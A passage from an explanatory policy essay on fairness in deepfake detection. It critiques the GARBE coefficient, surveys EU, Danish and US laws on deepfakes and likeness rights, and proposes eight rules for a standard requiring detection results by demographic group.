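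The coefficient also depends on whether testers count failures or successes. The original detector missed 5% of fakes in one group and 20% in the other, which gives a coefficient of 0.6. Its detection rates, 95% and 80%, describe the same results but give a coefficient of 0.09. When errors are rare, the coefficient is mostly noise. If one group has no false alarms in 300 trials and the other has one, the coefficient is 1, the worst possible. GARBE may be of some use for comparing matchers of similar accuracy on large tests, but a standard should never rely on it without the underlying rates.

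### What guidance and laws require

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, November 2024) is the US standards agency's main document on the subject. It surveys techniques such as watermarking and detection but imposes no duties, so it can't require a vendor to report results by group.

The EU's AI Act does impose duties, but they concern labels. According to Denmark's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, Article 50 requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and those who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose it, from 2 August 2026. In June, the Commission was still working on a code of practice for marking and labelling, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). A label does not depend on whose face is in the picture, so the duty should treat groups alike where publishers obey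 it, but the people who copied Divya Perumal's face were never likely to obey it.

Elsewhere, Article 13 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for the particular groups customers will use it on. A tool that police use to judge the reliability of evidence may count as high-risk, but a platform's ordinary detector probably does not. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month.

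Denmark has gone further in giving ordinary people a right of their own. On 8 October 2026, Culture Minister Zenia Stampe introduced a bill against sharing realistic digital imitations of people without their consent, and she hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. The bill follows a political agreement of June 2025. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that it still permits satire and political criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others.

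The earlier draft, which Denmark had notified to the European Commission, shows how the right would work. It protects a person's appearance and voice until 50 years after death. It applies to everyone, including foreigners, whereas a separate right for performers is limited to nationals and residents of the European Economic Area. The right is mainly meant to make it easier to have a fake removed. Karttunen (2026) points out in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* that under the EU's Digital Services Act, a person who reports content has to explain precisely why it is illegal. With the new right, she can explain that the video imitates her and that she did not agree to it.

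Some experts think the new right adds little. Danish law already covers some deepfakes through its rules on identity theft, defamation and marketing, and Karttunen reports a view that better enforcement might achieve more. But according to the draft, identity theft and defamation are normally matters for private prosecution, so the victim usually has to bring the case. Sending a notice to a platform is much cheaper. *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands*, a Wolters Kluwer legal blog article, supports the aim but objects to the legal framework. Karttunen likewise notes that copyright normally protects creative works, and a face or voice is not one.

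The satire exception is also disputed. Justitia, a Danish think tank, worried that nobody would know when satire became forbidden misinformation, a term that Danish law does not clearly define. A member of parliament put the objection to the minister in *Spørgsmål 29*, a written question from the culture committee (Kulturudvalget). Stampe told B.T. that the line will be hard to draw and that the courts will have to draw it.

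Even with a perfect definition, the right would not protect everyone equally. The draft treats performers more favourably, adding their right to the Copyright Act's rule on compensation but ordinary people's right only to its rule on removing unlawful copies. Karttunen explains that large platforms would block the content only inside Denmark. Perumal, a foreigner, could in principle use the law, but her patients in Auckland would still see the advertisement. The rule would not cover the fake orthopaedic surgeon, because a person who doesn't exist has no right to consent. Most importantly, a victim has to find the fake before she can report it.

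The US bill, the NO FAKES Act, would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness. Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026), and in mid-July it was moving to the full Senate (Siler, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Marsha Blackburn, presents it as protection for students and "everyday Americans" as well as artists (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

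Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) goes further and describes a duty to monitor for AI-generated likenesses, with liability of up to $750,000 per work. If that is accurate, the bill could raise the share of fakes that platforms find, which no removal right does. It would also give platforms a strong reason to remove too much. If a platform expects wrongly removing a video to cost $100 and wrongly leaving one up to cost $750,000, it saves money by removing any video with more than about a 0.013% chance of being an unlicensed fake. Groups with higher false alarm rates would have more of their genuine videos removed. According to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*, several senators raised free-speech concerns in committee but said they expected to resolve them before the full vote.

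| Instrument | Shares of coverage it could raise | Does it demand results by group? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | Enrolled and found, by exposing gaps in face and voice matching | Yes, without a pass mark |
| NIST's overview | Found, indirectly | No |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Found, where publishers label their fakes | No |
| Danish bill | Eligible and acted on | No |
| NO FAKES bill | Eligible and acted on; found, if it includes monitoring | Not in its reported duties |

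Other countries have mostly chosen criminal penalties or mandatory labels. IP Helpdesk describes new offences in France and Italy and labelling rules in China. A company could obey all of these laws even if its detection software missed four times as many fakes of one group as of another.

### Requirements for a standard

A standard that dealt with the gaps found so far would need at least these eight rules.

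1. Platforms publish all four shares of coverage every year, for each group and each service. At present outsiders can't tell whether few removal requests on YouTube mean few harmful fakes or poor matching. Platforms do not know most users' ancestry, so they would have to pay for surveys of volunteers who state their own. They would object that the figures help competitors and show scammers whom to target.

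2. Vendors report missed fakes and false alarms separately for each group, at the threshold that customers use, with the number of people tested. Studies of AI-Face disagree about which skin tones fare worst, and some of the widest gaps come from groups with a handful of images. At 1,000 genuine items and 1,000 fakes per group, a test of 14 groups needs 28,000 items. Small developers would object to the cost, so a public body should probably run one shared test. It could begin with the 456 trained voice detectors that El Kheir and colleagues have released.

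3. No group's false alarm rate may exceed 1% where software acts automatically, and every group's detection rate must reach a minimum. An update may not narrow a gap by making any group worse off. This rules out the trick of flagging everything. Xception, which flagged 13.5% of genuine faces in Casual Conversations v2, would fail, and its operator could use it only to sort videos for human review. Vendors would call the limit unrealistic. Some supporters of equal rates would object that it tolerates gaps.

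4. Testers use media as people receive them, and renew the test every six months. Compression and newer forgery tools both make detectors much less accurate. On voice fakes that someone had played and re-recorded, El Kheir and colleagues found average equal error rates between 41.6% and 47.5%, depending on the front end. Volunteers would have to consent to new fakes twice a year, which makes this perhaps the most expensive rule. Vendors would dislike how far their advertised accuracy fell.

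5. Vendors list the languages they have tested and describe all others as untested, and platforms impose no automatic penalties in untested languages. Experts could not analyse Khmer audio with some tools. Platforms would need reviewers who speak the languages, and would object to paying for small markets. Some speakers might object too, because fakes of them could stay up longer while a person checks.

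6. A person reviews every flag from a general detector before a platform removes a video or publicly calls it fake. Otherwise people whose recordings software has cleaned, or who speak through a synthetic voice, could lose genuine videos automatically. In the first section's example, group A's 10,000 videos produce 590 flags, which is about 49 hours of work at five minutes each. Victims' groups could fairly object to the delay. A platform could meet them halfway by limiting how widely a flagged video spreads until the review is over.

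7. Anyone can report a fake of themselves without an account, an enrolled face or a web address, and platforms share fingerprints of confirmed impersonation scams. Perumal had no way to report hers to Meta, and StopNCII accepts only intimate images. Platforms would have to check who is reporting, and free-speech groups would expect politicians to report satire and genuine recordings. The rule therefore needs a right of appeal and a penalty for dishonest reports, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks.

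8. Platforms offer enrolment to anyone who reports a first fake, accept more than one way of proving identity, and delete the template on a fixed date unless the person renews it. Low enrolment did more than inaccurate software to reduce coverage in the first example above. Privacy advocates may still object to any growth in stored biometric data. Platforms would point out that looser identity checks make it easier for a stalker to enrol as the victim, so the alternatives to a government ID, such as a check in person at a bank or post office, would cost money to run.
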